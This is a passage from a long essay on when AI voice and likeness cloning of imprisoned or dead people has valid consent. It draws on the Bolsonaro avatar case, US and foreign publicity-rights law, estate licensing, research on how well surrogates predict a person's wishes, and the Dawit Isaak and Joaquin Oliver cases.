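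Sometimes there is no safe way to ask her. Guards may listen to legal visits, or the police may arrest lawyers who carry messages. The checker then has only what she said and recorded before her arrest, and if that isn't enough, it should refuse to voice her. It can still help the volunteer write a speech in his own name about what she stands for. That doesn't require an answer from her, but the volunteer should consider whether the speech could still count against her under the order.

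Reporters may ask the publisher whether the prisoner approved the speech. If the publisher says yes about some prisoners and "no comment" about others, the prison can work out which ones to question. To protect them, the publisher has to give the same answer about everyone who could be punished for consenting. It could say, for example, that it confirms permission privately and never discusses how. Readers then have to trust the publisher more than they would like, and a dishonest publisher could give the same answer without having permission. When someone can consent without risking punishment, the publisher should disclose the details.

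### What to write down

A consent record normally protects everyone involved, but a signed consent from Bolsonaro in a company's files would have been the proof Moraes was asking for. The companies he might have used may be within the courts' reach. Souza quotes a lawyer who said that HeyGen and ElevenLabs had recently agreed to share information with the TSE.

Having no records is also dangerous, because a campaign could lose a court case without them. Under the March amendments, a judge can make the defendant prove that synthetic content was lawful when manipulation would be too difficult for the accuser to prove. The defendant must then show how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information is true.

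The company can keep its record of how the recording was made separate from its record of the leader's permission. The first can include the script, the name of the software, the date and the account that ordered the job. The company doesn't need to store the name of the person who carried her answer or a copy of her handwriting. For her permission, it could note only that a reviewer had confirmed it by the company's usual procedure. Even that note might be dangerous, because a court could order the reviewer to testify. If her agreement alone would be enough to convict her, the company probably shouldn't take the job unless she has knowingly accepted that risk.

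The lawyer can keep a fuller statement and use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, to show that the statement existed by a certain date without revealing it. The lawyer writes down what the leader agreed to, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the text, and sends the company only the code. If the leader is later free and wants to prove that she agreed, the lawyer produces the statement, and anyone can run it through the same function and check that the codes match. The method protects only the company's files, and a court that learns of the code may demand the statement from the lawyer.

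The company must decide all this before taking the job. Destroying records after a court has asked for them is a crime in many countries, and putting an invented refusal in the file would be worse than keeping no file. The company should also tell the lawyer exactly what it stores and which authorities could obtain it, so that the leader can take that into account when she answers.

### Silence and past tolerance

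Silence is evidence of agreement only when the person knew about the use and could safely have objected. A film star who sees her cloned voice in a national advertisement, has an agent, and says nothing for a year has probably accepted it. A prisoner who has no television and faces punishment for any public statement would be silent whether or not she agreed, so her silence shouldn't change the checker's estimate.

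The lawyers' point about Bolsonaro's sons is stronger than mere silence because he had years to object, first as a president with an enormous audience and then as a free man, and they say he never did. This is decent evidence that he didn't mind Flávio using his photograph and old speeches, but much weaker evidence about an avatar that used his face to say new things.

The risk to him had also changed. When he was free, he faced no penalty for a poster or a video clip with his face on it. By 25 July, a statement in his name could move him from house arrest to a cell. Someone who happily lets his sons use his picture may feel differently under that risk. Past tolerance should count for less whenever the penalty has risen since the person last had a chance to object.

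It also covers only the people he tolerated. *Os 'Bolsonaros de IA' que fazem campanha até contra Flávio* (Tavares, 2026) reports at least ten other AI videos of Bolsonaro on social media within five days of the convention. In one, he weeps and asks viewers to press the cross below his photo to help him win the election, though he can't run in it. In another, he celebrates a release order that didn't exist. One avatar says that AI made the video, regrets choosing Flávio as a "puppet" candidate, and recommends Lula.

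The pro-Lula video and the convention avatar both disclosed that they were synthetic, and both made Bolsonaro endorse somebody. Few people would take the pro-Lula video for his real opinion, partly because it says he is ineligible until Jesus returns, so it works as satire. The release order is more harmful because a supporter could believe it. The trust between father and sons can't excuse a stranger's video. But a voice company that accepted "he never objected before" from anyone would have no reason to turn these makers away.

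Lawsuits over such videos soon involved both main campaigns, according to *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (Maia, 2026). Bolsonaro could not easily help sort them out. If he had publicly disowned the hostile avatars but kept quiet about his son's, people would have taken his silence as approval, and Moraes wanted to know whether he had approved that avatar.

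### Permission from the people holding her

Now suppose the request comes from the other side. The interior ministry asks a voice company to clone the leader so that the clone can urge her supporters to stay at home. It supplies a signed consent and a new video in which she reads out a random phrase chosen by the company. The face and voice match, so every automatic check passes.

The company should treat this as no consent. A ministry that controls her cell, her food and her visits can probably produce a yes whether or not she means it, so the yes is almost no evidence of what she wants. She also can't withdraw it later.

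The request itself is also suspicious. If she really wants to call for calm, the ministry can record her, since it has her there with a camera. It needs a clone only for words she hasn't said, or for more words than she is willing to say.

This applies to anyone who holds her and wants something from her words, including kidnappers and a faction of her own party that is hiding her. The consent becomes usable if she confirms it after her release, or to a lawyer she chose herself, with none of the captors in the room. A company might lose a genuine appeal for calm by waiting, but the loss is small because she can make that appeal in her own voice.

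Refusals that captors obtain need different handling. Suppose the leader recorded a standing instruction before her arrest that allowed her party to clone her for election speeches. The prison now releases a note in which she withdraws it. The note is weak evidence of what she wants, but the company should usually stop anyway, because she may have chosen to write it to protect herself. If a new speech appears the next day, the authorities may conclude that the note was a trick and punish her.

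Bolsonaro's denial barely changes the probability that he had agreed to the first avatar, but it was a good reason not to make a second one without hearing from him privately. He had told a judge that he authorized nothing, and another speech in his voice would have given the judge a reason to doubt him.

A prisoner who foresees this could say in her standing instruction that her party should ignore any retraction she makes in custody unless a particular friend confirms it, and that she accepts the consequences. The company would then be following her decision about the risk instead of guessing how much risk she would accept.

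### Helping someone defy a court

It is harder to say whether an AI company should help someone speak in breach of a court order, because in Bolsonaro's case a functioning court issued the order after a conviction. Many people would still want to hear him, and voters who admire him have a fair interest in knowing whom he backs. Flávio's lawyers argued that a leader's support for an ally is an ordinary part of political life. A company that obeys every court order will also enforce bad ones. If the court serves the government that jailed the speaker, obeying it helps that government silence him.

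The lawyers also compared the avatar to the paper masks of Lula from the 2018 campaign, when Lula was in prison and Fernando Haddad ran in his place under the slogan "Haddad is Lula". The comparison holds for the transfer of popularity, which both campaigns wanted, but not for authorization. Someone in a paper mask is visibly speaking for himself, so nobody could leave a Haddad rally believing that Lula had said something new.

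On the other hand, a court may have good reasons for keeping a man convicted of plotting a coup out of the next election. His conviction had suspended his political rights under the constitution, and the order cited this. Judges hear both parties and publish their reasons, while a company reviewer may have only an hour and the customer's version of events. If companies chose which courts to obey, they would be choosing which politicians got to speak, and voters couldn't remove them for choosing badly.

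The strongest objection is that someone else bears the punishment. A foreign company that helped make the avatar might have faced a fine or a takedown order, but Moraes was threatening to move Bolsonaro from his house to a closed prison. The company would have been risking Bolsonaro's liberty, and his lawyers say he hadn't agreed to this. If so, a company that knew about the order of 17 July should have declined the job, even if it thought the order was wrong.

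The court's independence matters to the argument about obedience, and Brazil's courts show fairly good signs of it. In September the TSE ruled for an opposition candidate against the sitting president's party. In August it had unanimously upheld an order for a pro-Lula congressman to take down an unlabelled AI video mocking Flávio, after a complaint by Flávio's party. A government that controlled the court wouldn't have lost the September case, although a sceptic could see that ruling as a returned favour because Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques to the Supreme Court.

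Moraes is more controversial. He supervised the sentence, found the breach, imposed the speech ban and then asked the question about the avatar. *Sequência de decisões transforma Moraes em "tribunal eleitoral paralelo"* (Vilela, 2026) reports criticism that his decisions had made him a parallel electoral court. *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that three TSE members thought the avatar was a matter for their court. Judges who openly disagree about jurisdiction are at least not all taking orders from the same place. But independence doesn't make an order well judged, and a ban on political statements through anyone, in any medium, is very broad. A company that objects can say so publicly or support an appeal without making a clone.

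A judge's independence does not make a prisoner's answer more reliable. Bolsonaro faced the same penalty for saying yes whether the judge was fair or corrupt, so he had the same reason to say no.

Where the courts do take orders from the government, a company has a better reason to ignore a speech ban. But the prisoner is usually in more danger there, because there is no independent judge to limit the punishment. A company that decides to help therefore needs stronger evidence than usual that she knows about the speech, wants it made, and has accepted what may happen to her because of it.

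## Who can legally give permission for the dead

Unlike a prisoner, who may be reachable later through a lawyer, a dead person can't be consulted, so many legal systems pass the decision about permission to someone else, such as a widow, a foundation or a company that bought the rights.

In a hypothetical case, a singer died in 2022 without a will, leaving a husband and two children. An insurance company wants to use her voice in a radio advertisement and sends a voice company her husband's signed permission. The signature is genuine, but the voice company still has to find out whether any right in her voice survived her death, whether that right has expired, whether her husband can license it alone, and whether it covers advertisements. The answers depend first on where she lived.

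### Where the person lived

American courts usually decide whether a person's right of publicity survives death by applying the law of the place where the person had their permanent home, or domicile, when they died. Joe Lawlor, a lawyer quoted in Haynes Boone's *Lawlor on ABC7 Bay Area* (2024), estimated that only around half of US states protect a performer's likeness after death, so many people leave no publicity right to license.

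Marilyn Monroe died at her house in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors told the tax authorities that her home was in New York, which saved the estate from California's inheritance tax. Decades later, the company that owned her rights argued that her home had been in California, because California recognised such rights after death and New York didn't. In 2012 a federal appeals court held the company to the executors' account and ruled against it. The estate of Diana, Princess of Wales, also lost a California case, against a company selling Diana dolls and plates, because she had been domiciled in Britain, which has no such right.

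A checker can usually find the person's domicile in the probate file, the court's record of the estate. Domicile doesn't always determine which law applies, though. Indiana's statute protects a personality for 100 years after death and is written to apply wherever the person lived. An advertisement that runs in several countries may need a separate check in each.

### One husband and two children

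Suppose the singer lived in California. Under section 3344.1 of the state's Civil Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, her husband inherits 50% of the rights and her two children inherit 25% each. The heirs can exercise the rights only if those who agree together hold "more than a one-half interest".

The husband has exactly 50%, so he can't license the voice alone. With either child he has 75% and can license it, even if the other child objects. The two children together also have exactly 50%, so they can't license it without him. If he wants the advertisement and both children object, nobody can give permission.

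If one of the children had died leaving three children of her own, those grandchildren would share her 25%, which would count only if two of the three agreed. The husband could then reach 75% with the support of two grandchildren, even if his surviving child did not agree.

The majority rule applies only if the singer hadn't already transferred her publicity rights. She could have left them to a foundation, which would then decide without the family, or sold them to a record label in 1995. A will can transfer them without mentioning her voice, because a clause giving "everything else" to her sister includes them. The checker should therefore ask for the will and any sale contract before counting heirs.

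If she lived in New York, her heirs would need at least 51%, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 50-F — Right of publicity*. That differs from California's rule only for someone holding between 50% and 51%, but the shares themselves may also differ. When a New Yorker dies without a will, the spouse takes the first $50,000 and half of the rest. If the singer's likeness was worth $1 million and she owned nothing else, her husband's share would be

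$50,000 + ½ × $950,000 = $525,000

or 52.5%, and he could sign alone. The same arithmetic works for a likeness worth up to $2.5 million. If she also left cash, the $50,000 could come out of that, and he would be back at 50%. A voice company shouldn't try to settle this itself when it can ask one of the children to sign too.

The date of death is also easy to overlook in New York. The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect* that the right covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021. That includes the singer, who died about a year after the cutoff, but still excludes Monroe.

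In Tennessee, the husband and the two children would each inherit a third. The state's ELVIS Act of 2024 has no majority rule for heirs who disagree, so a careful company would want all three signatures.

### What the American laws cover

The table compares those three state laws with the NO FAKES bill, which would create a right across the United States.

| | California | New York | Tennessee | NO FAKES bill |
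|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | 10 years, then renewable five-year periods, up to 70 years in all |
| Who may consent | Whoever received the rights by will or contract, otherwise heirs with more than 50% | The same, but heirs need at least 51% | Executors, heirs or buyers | Heirs or buyers, in a signed document that describes the uses |
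| Registration | Needed before the owner can recover damages | Needed before the owner can sue | None | Needed for renewals, optional before that |
| Satire and news | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them | Exempt if "bona fide" |
| Political campaigns | Exempt | Exempt | No separate exemption | No separate exemption |

California and New York publish their registries online, so the voice company can look the singer up in a few minutes. An entry gives the claimant's name, address and grounds for the claim. But it is only a sworn claim, and neither statute requires the state to investigate it before posting. If the husband had wrongly registered himself as sole owner, the entry would look the same as a correct one. A missing entry doesn't prove that there is no owner, because an owner can register later and claim for any use after that.

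Laws of this kind first covered merchandise and advertising, so the insurance company's request is the easy case. California's law mostly exempted films, books and records under what the California Senate Judiciary Committee calls the "expressive works" exemption. AB 1836, an amendment in force since 1 January 2025 according to Davis+Gilbert, narrowed that exemption. Anyone who makes or distributes a realistic computer-generated replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in a film or recording now needs prior consent, and owes at least $10,000 without it.

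The amendment came a year too late to apply to the George Carlin special. If it had applied, the makers would probably have argued that the special was satire, which is still exempt. The exemption isn't limited to satire of the dead person, so jokes about guns in Carlin's voice might qualify, but it's unclear from the text whether the exemption covers a performance that substitutes for his own act.

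Until December 2025, New York let film-makers use a dead performer's replica without permission if they put a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits. The law treated a disclosed replica as unlikely to deceive anyone about authorization. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) removed that exception, so a disclaimer no longer replaces consent. It also extended the rule from scripted works and live music to audiovisual works and sound recordings in general. The old definition had excluded new recordings that merely imitated a voice, which would have let voice clones avoid the rule, and the act removed that exclusion too. Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp report that the changes took effect when the governor signed them on 11 December 2025.

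The replica rule protects only people who made a living by acting, singing, dancing or playing an instrument. It does not cover a replica of a dead New York senator in a feature film, although the senator is protected against being used in an advertisement.

Under the new wording, a person is liable for a replica in New York only if they know it is a replica and know that the right holder hasn't authorized it. This gives people an incentive not to ask the family, since a refusal would give them that knowledge and without asking they can claim ignorance. A court might not accept deliberate ignorance as a defence, but the statute would be better if it addressed this explicitly, as the federal bill does. Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains that media companies are likewise liable only if they actually knew of the violation. It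 also warns that the federal government might challenge the law, following an executive order that President Trump issued on the day the governor signed the law.

It is less clear who is liable in California when a user of an AI system makes the replica. The *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), from the technology trade group CCIA, objected that "makes available" could include the company that deployed the system. The enacted law kept the phrase. Tennessee's ELVIS Act more directly makes toolmakers liable if a product's primary purpose or function is producing someone's voice or likeness without authorization. A general voice-cloning service can argue that unauthorized copying isn't its primary purpose.

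### Political speech and plain text

Likeness law in California and New York won't stop a fake political endorsement, because both states exempt uses in connection with "any political campaign". If the invented president who created the state pension had lived in New York, his family couldn't use the publicity statute to stop a party from cloning him for an advertisement five days before the vote.

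In California the answer is probably the same but less certain. The campaign exemption covers the entire subdivision that contains the new replica rule. But AB 1836 also added a list of replicas that need no consent, and campaigns aren't on it. A family could argue that this newer, more specific list is complete.

Legislators made the exemption because parties constantly quote dead presidents, and a grandson who supports the other side shouldn't be able to stop them from quoting Lincoln or Reagan. But the exemption predates cheap voice clones, and it treats a new speech in the same way as a photograph on a leaflet. Other laws may still apply, including election rules on deepfakes such as Brazil's ban, which holds even with permission. Even when a voice company has no legal duty to get permission, it can't infer from this whether the president would have agreed.

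The laws also offer little guidance when a chat model is asked only for text, because a letter in the singer's name isn't a replica of her voice or face. California and New York protect her name too, but mainly on goods and in advertisements. If somebody posts an invented letter from her about immigration, the heirs may have no claim under these statutes.

### The federal bill

The NO FAKES bill would remove the question of domicile. It covers every "human being, living or dead", whether or not the voice had commercial value, so it would protect a schoolteacher's voice as well as a singer's. But the schoolteacher's family would probably lose the right after ten years, because renewal requires public use of the voice or likeness in the last two of those years. The version that the committee reported in June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), counts the commercial availability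 of an old recording or film as use. The singer's heirs could therefore renew if her albums were still on sale and they filed a notice with the Copyright Office under penalty of perjury.

Families of people who died long ago could also claim the right. If a person died at least ten years before the bill became law, the right holder would have to register within 90 days after its effective date and show recent use. Martin Luther King Jr. was killed in 1968, so his estate could keep the right until 2038 at the latest.

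The requirement that a licence contain "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses" is useful to checkers. The husband's letter would have to mention the insurance advertisement, or at least advertising. A letter saying only "I agree to the use of her voice" wouldn't be enough. California and New York require prior consent but don't specify what that consent must contain.

The bill would protect general-purpose tools by making a voice company liable for its product only if the company designed or marketed it mainly to copy particular people without authorization, or if the product had little other commercial use. A user who publishes a clone would need permission beforehand, but the platform hosting it would become liable only after receiving a notice or a court order, or after deliberately avoiding one.

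The bill got further in 2026 than its two predecessors. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* said that new free-speech protections and a way to contest takedowns might give it its best chance yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, objected, and the bill did not pass.

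Cruz had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he now worried about its effect on satire from sites like The Onion and on the AI videos that Trump shares. The bill exempts satire, so The Onion would probably win a lawsuit. But the exemption covers only "bona fide" satire used "consistent with the public interest", and a small comedian might take a video down rather than pay a lawyer to find out whether it qualifies.

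### Countries that protect dignity or the family

American law treats a dead singer's voice as property that her heirs can sell. Other countries instead protect her dignity or her relatives' feelings, and the people who can object may not be her heirs.

Under Germany's art copyright act of 1907, anyone who publishes a portrait within ten years of the person's death needs the consent of the spouse and children or, if there are none, the parents. The act exempts images of contemporary history unless publication would harm a legitimate interest of these relatives. It doesn't mention voices, which the courts protect through a general right of personality. In 1989 a Hamburg court let the family of the comedian Heinz Erhardt, who had died ten years earlier, stop a radio advertisement that imitated his voice. The imitation didn't involve a computer, but the family would seem to have an easier case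 against a voice clone.

In Germany, the heirs' commercial claims last ten years. Protection of the dead person's dignity can last longer, but it weakens as people forget them. It also restricts fiction more than American law does. In 1971 the Constitutional Court, split three to three, left in place a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* because its ambitious villain resembled the actor Gustaf Gründgens, who had died in 1963. California law would almost certainly protect a novelist in Mann's position.

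Under China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents have the right to object. Other close relatives can act if none of them is alive. The code sets no time limit, so protection lasts roughly as long as the person has close relatives living. It bars forging a likeness by technical means and applies the likeness rules to voices too. In 2024 the father of Qiao Renliang, a singer and actor who died in 2016, demanded that strangers take down AI videos in which his son seemed to greet fans. He said nobody had asked the family and the videos reopened their wounds. Some fans found the videos comforting, but under this system the family's distress counts for more.

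In 2025, Denmark's government presented an amendment to copyright law that would protect everyone, famous or not, against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice until 50 years after death. It would exempt satire and parody unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm others.

Indian judges have protected living stars, including the singer Arijit Singh in 2024, against voice clones, but have given the dead much less protection. In 2023 the Delhi High Court refused the request of the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's father to stop a film based on his son's life. The judge held that the son's rights of privacy and publicity ended when he died and that the father couldn't inherit them. If the invented singer had lived in Delhi, that reasoning would leave her husband with nothing to license, though he could still tell the voice company what she would have wanted.

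Data-protection law rarely settles who can give permission for the dead, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to dead people's data. Member states can make their own rules for it.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and the choice between opting out and asking first

OpenAI's Sora app had no consent check for dead historical figures when it launched in September 2025. Bernice King asked people to stop making videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate jointly announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of him at the estate's request. OpenAI acknowledged a strong free-speech interest in depicting historical figures but accepted that families should ultimately control how those figures are depicted. Representatives of other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude someone.

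Georgia law gave the King estate some support. King lived in Atlanta, and in a 1982 dispute over plastic busts of him, Georgia's Supreme Court ruled that the right of publicity survives death, even if the person never made money from it while alive. The busts were merchandise, though, and a user's short satirical video would have been a harder case.

Under an opt-out system, the company can voice any dead person until somebody entitled to object does so. Its main advantage is that the company can still voice historical figures, even those whose descendants nobody can trace. It also costs the company very little, which is presumably part of its appeal to the company.

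Opting out puts the burden on families, who have to know that the app exists and find the right form. By then, other people may have copied the videos elsewhere. King's estate has lawyers and a famous name, but a family whose daughter died in a car crash last year may learn of a clone only when a friend sends it to them. The company also has to decide who can speak for an estate. OpenAI's announcement mentioned authorized representatives and estate owners without explaining how the company would verify them. Without such checks, an impostor could have a figure removed from an app.

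Asking the heirs first prevents these harms but gives them a veto. It also silences anyone whose heirs are missing or can't agree, as with the singer's husband and children. A total ban on unlicensed depictions would hurt historians much more than advertisers, who can afford licences.

A company should ask permission before generating anything that people will take as the dead person's own new statement or performance, but it can deal with complaints about satire and history afterwards. Sora applied one default to both, and a user could get a civil-rights lesson or an insulting fake speech from the same prompt box. If a company can't tell the two apart, it should ask first for people who died recently, since their close relatives are more likely to be alive and to be hurt by it.

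### What an estate's signature is worth

Some companies ask the estate before using a dead person's voice. In July 2024 ElevenLabs announced it had licensed the voices of Judy Garland, James Dean, Burt Reynolds and Laurence Olivier from their estates for its Reader app, which reads users' articles and books aloud. Olivier lived in England, where no right of publicity survives death, so the company seems to have sought permission that English law might not have required.

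Garland's estate can't have approved the texts, because each listener chooses them. Someone could load a newspaper editorial that she would have hated. That does little harm when one person listens alone and knows it isn't really her, so the estate's general agreement seems enough, but it wouldn't be enough for a broadcast of the same editorial. In November 2025 ElevenLabs opened a marketplace for commercial projects, where a business asks for a particular voice and the rights holder decides on each request. This is an improvement on a blanket licence, because an advertiser has to describe the project first.

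Even a signature on the exact script shows only that the signer could license the voice and chose to. During the 2018 Super Bowl, Ram Trucks ran an advertisement with Martin Luther King Jr.'s voice, taken from a sermon he had given exactly fifty years before. The company that manages the estate's licences had approved it, although King warned his congregation in the same sermon about advertisers and about spending too much on cars. The permission was valid, and it allowed King's own words to be used to sell trucks. With a voice clone, the estate could have approved words he never said.

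The people who sign may also disagree with each other. Bernice King said publicly that neither she nor the King Center, which she runs, had approved the truck advertisement. Four years earlier, her brothers had outvoted her two to one on selling their father's Nobel medal. A majority vote among the children can determine whose signature is valid, but it is a poor way to find out what their father thought.

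Rights can also pass to owners who barely knew the person, or never met them. Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. His share passed to his widow, who had hardly known Monroe, and in 2011 a brand-management company bought the rights. That company could legitimately sell a licence in some places, but it has no special knowledge of Monroe's opinions. New York's statute requires heirs who exercise the rights to act in good faith towards the other owners, but not towards the dead person.

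An estate's signature is better evidence of the dead person's views if the estate usually refuses requests that person would have opposed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the singer would have supported the message, and that her estate signs 80% of the paid requests she would have supported and 60% of those she would have opposed. Its signature then raises the probability that she would have supported the message only to 57%. If the estate signed just 5% of the requests she would have opposed, its signature would raise the probability to 94%. A checker should therefore ask an estate what it has turned down. If it has never refused anyone who paid, its signature settles the legal question but is almost no evidence of what the dead person would have wanted.

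## What relatives and allies can say about a person's wishes

The singer's husband may know whether she would have wanted the insurance advertisement, even if an estate's signature is weak evidence of that. Most people never record a standing instruction about synthetic voices, so the checker's best source is usually somebody who knew the person well, though that source often has an interest in the outcome too.

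### Substituted judgment

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades. When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of dialysis for someone in a coma, where the surrogate should try to work out what that patient would have chosen.

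If the singer's husband says, "I'd love to hear her on the radio again," he is telling the voice company what he wants. If he says, "It would keep her memory alive," he is arguing about what is good for her. If he says, "She turned down two insurers because one had refused to pay for her father's care," he is offering substituted judgment, a view of what she would have chosen, and it counts against the licence he has just signed.

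A relative has to judge both whether the person would have let software speak in her voice and whether she would have said these words. Relatives tend to know more about what she would have said. For example, a woman who died in 2022 may have complained about insurers for years without ever mentioning voice clones.

An earlier refusal is excellent evidence because the offer was real and she probably gave up money by declining it. A letter shows what she thought in private, though she might not have said it in public. Published views are hard for a relative to invent, but they can become outdated, and they don't show that she would have lent her voice to a campaign supporting those views. The checker should ask for evidence dated before anyone wanted the recording, including any that contradicts the husband's account. If he can't think of anything she would have disagreed with him about, he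 may be giving his own views instead of hers.

### How often relatives guess right

Researchers test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, then separately asking the surrogates to guess the patients' answers. Shalowitz and colleagues describe a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios. The surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

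A crude rule predicted patients' wishes as accurately as their surrogates did. It assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. A relative who offers only a general impression may therefore add little to what a stranger could guess.

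Even a high accuracy score can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered hypothetical strokes. The surrogates were right 87% of the time about whether the patient would want a procedure to remove a clot. But 181 of the patients didn't want it, so always guessing no would have been right 90.5% of the time. The surrogates said yes for 11 patients, only two of whom wanted the procedure. Similarly, if most people would refuse to be cloned, a relative who says someone would agree is claiming that person is an exception.

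Relatives' confidence that they know a person's wishes is an imperfect guide to whether they do. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question, though confident people tended to be more accurate. On average, people matched their partner's exact answer on 5.1 of 11 questions, but correctly judged whether something was important to their partner on 8.6. A widow may similarly know that her husband opposed a pension cut without knowing whether he would have called it a betrayal.

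It isn't clear how much prior conversations help. Shalowitz and colleagues report that they made no difference, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a small study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy. In another small study, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values.

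Surrogates also bring in their own views. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they had decided by the patient's best interests instead of the patient's wishes. A review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* found that families predicted patients' wishes better when specifically told to use substituted judgment. The voice company should therefore ask the husband "What would she have said?" rather than "Are you happy with this?"

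The 68% comes from choices about medical treatment, so it shouldn't be applied directly to speeches. As a rough guide, if the checker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she would have agreed, and the husband is right 68% of the time whether the true answer is yes or no, then his yes raises that chance to 68%. By the earlier formula, that justifies going ahead only if the harm of being wrong is at most about twice the good of being right.

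A relative is less likely to get a whole speech right than a single choice. If the speech makes five independent claims and the relative has a 68% chance of being right about each, the chance that all five are right is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Real claims aren't independent, and a daughter may know her mother's politics thoroughly, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, each added claim is another chance for error, which is a good reason to keep the script short.

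### Dawit Isaak's article

Dawit Isaak, a Swedish-Eritrean journalist, co-owned Setit, Eritrea's first independent newspaper. The Eritrean government has held him without trial since 2001. On World Press Freedom Day in May 2023, the Swedish newspaper Expressen published an AI-written article in his name, "An Ode to Free Speech".

The request came from Pressbyrån, a chain of shops that sells newspapers, working with the Swedish section of Reporters Without Borders. Pressbyrån's marketing manager said the family had given permission, according to The Drum's *AI gives voice to imprisoned Swedish-Eritrean journalist* (2023). The makers gave the software, which The Drum identifies as GPT-4, up to 36,000 words from Isaak's published and censored articles, according to the campaign's own account on the advertising site LBBOnline. His family and journalists who knew his work reviewed the text as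 it developed.

The evidence that the words fit Isaak's views was fairly good, because he had worked for a free press and the reviewers could compare each sentence with his own writing. There was no comparable evidence that he would have wanted a machine to write under his name, because he was arrested two decades before anyone could have asked him.

The free-expression network IFEX called the project "an extraordinary demonstration" of AI supporting free expression. The campaign described its own article as controversial, understandably, because a retailer gained publicity from an opinion piece published in the name of Isaak, who couldn't refuse. The makers also had thousands of words he had written, some of them censored, and could have printed those without guessing. They argue that an old article would have attracted less attention, which is probably true. Expressen's deputy editor also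 explained to readers why the paper had published the piece, so few of them can have thought that Isaak had smuggled it out.

Dawit Isaak may still be alive, which makes his family's responsibility heavier than an heir's. The Committee to Protect Journalists' profile *Dawit Isaak* reports that his whereabouts and health are unknown and that Eritrea has allowed no visits from relatives or lawyers. When the detained journalists smuggled out a message in 2002, the government moved them to secret locations. A checker should have asked the family whether the article might bring a similar punishment, and whether they could defend each paragraph to him if he came home. His return is still possible, and Tunbäck and Larsson (2025), in *Press Eritrea to Free Dawit Isaak*, took new hope from Eritrea's release of 13 prisoners after 18 years without trial.

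### Joaquin Oliver, from a script to an interview

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. His parents, Manuel and Patricia, have campaigned for stricter gun laws ever since, and they have voiced him in three increasingly open-ended ways.

In the 2020 voting video, part of the Unfinished Votes project, a deepfake of Joaquin delivered a fixed script that his parents could approve. The Shotline, a website launched in 2024, let people send members of Congress recorded calls in the cloned voices of people killed by guns, including Joaquin. Spencer (2024) reported in *The voices of kids murdered in the Parkland mass shooting* that the calls went to lawmakers who supported the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. The campaign again fixed the words beforehand, but strangers decided when to send them.

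In August 2025, Jim Acosta, a former CNN correspondent, interviewed an avatar of Joaquin for five minutes. Joaquin's parents had proposed the interview for what would have been his 25th birthday. According to Semafor, the avatar discussed basketball and Star Wars and said it believed in combining tougher gun laws with help for mental health and "community engagement". The software composed the answers using things Joaquin had written, said and posted online. His father told The Daily Beast that a New York company built the avatar and that the material included Joaquin's fictional stories.

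Joaquin's avatar drew on his fiction, so it may present a character's opinions as his own. Its answer about gun laws also sounds more like a chatbot than a teenager. Even a perfect copy of Joaquin at 17 wouldn't show what he would have thought at 25, after seven more years of the debate the avatar was commenting on.

Critics called the interview a "grotesque puppet show" (TheWrap, *Jim Acosta’s Interview With AI Parkland Shooting Victim Torched*) and "insane and evil" (Mediaite, *Dad Hits Back At Critics Slamming Jim Acosta Talk With AI Model*). Manuel Oliver replied that they had "the wrong problem", meaning that they should be upset about the shootings, and that hearing his son Joaquin's voice was worth any criticism. Wanting to hear that voice is a good reason for a father to talk to an avatar at home, but it isn't evidence that Joaquin would have wanted to lobby Congress.

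The critics were too hard on the parents. Nobody had a better claim to speak for their 17-year-old son, and they never hid what they were doing. A checker should still have asked them for anything he had said about guns before the shooting. If he had said nothing, it would be a guess to have his voice say "I want this law", but the parents could truthfully say in their own voices, "Our son was killed, and we want this law."

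### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the judge

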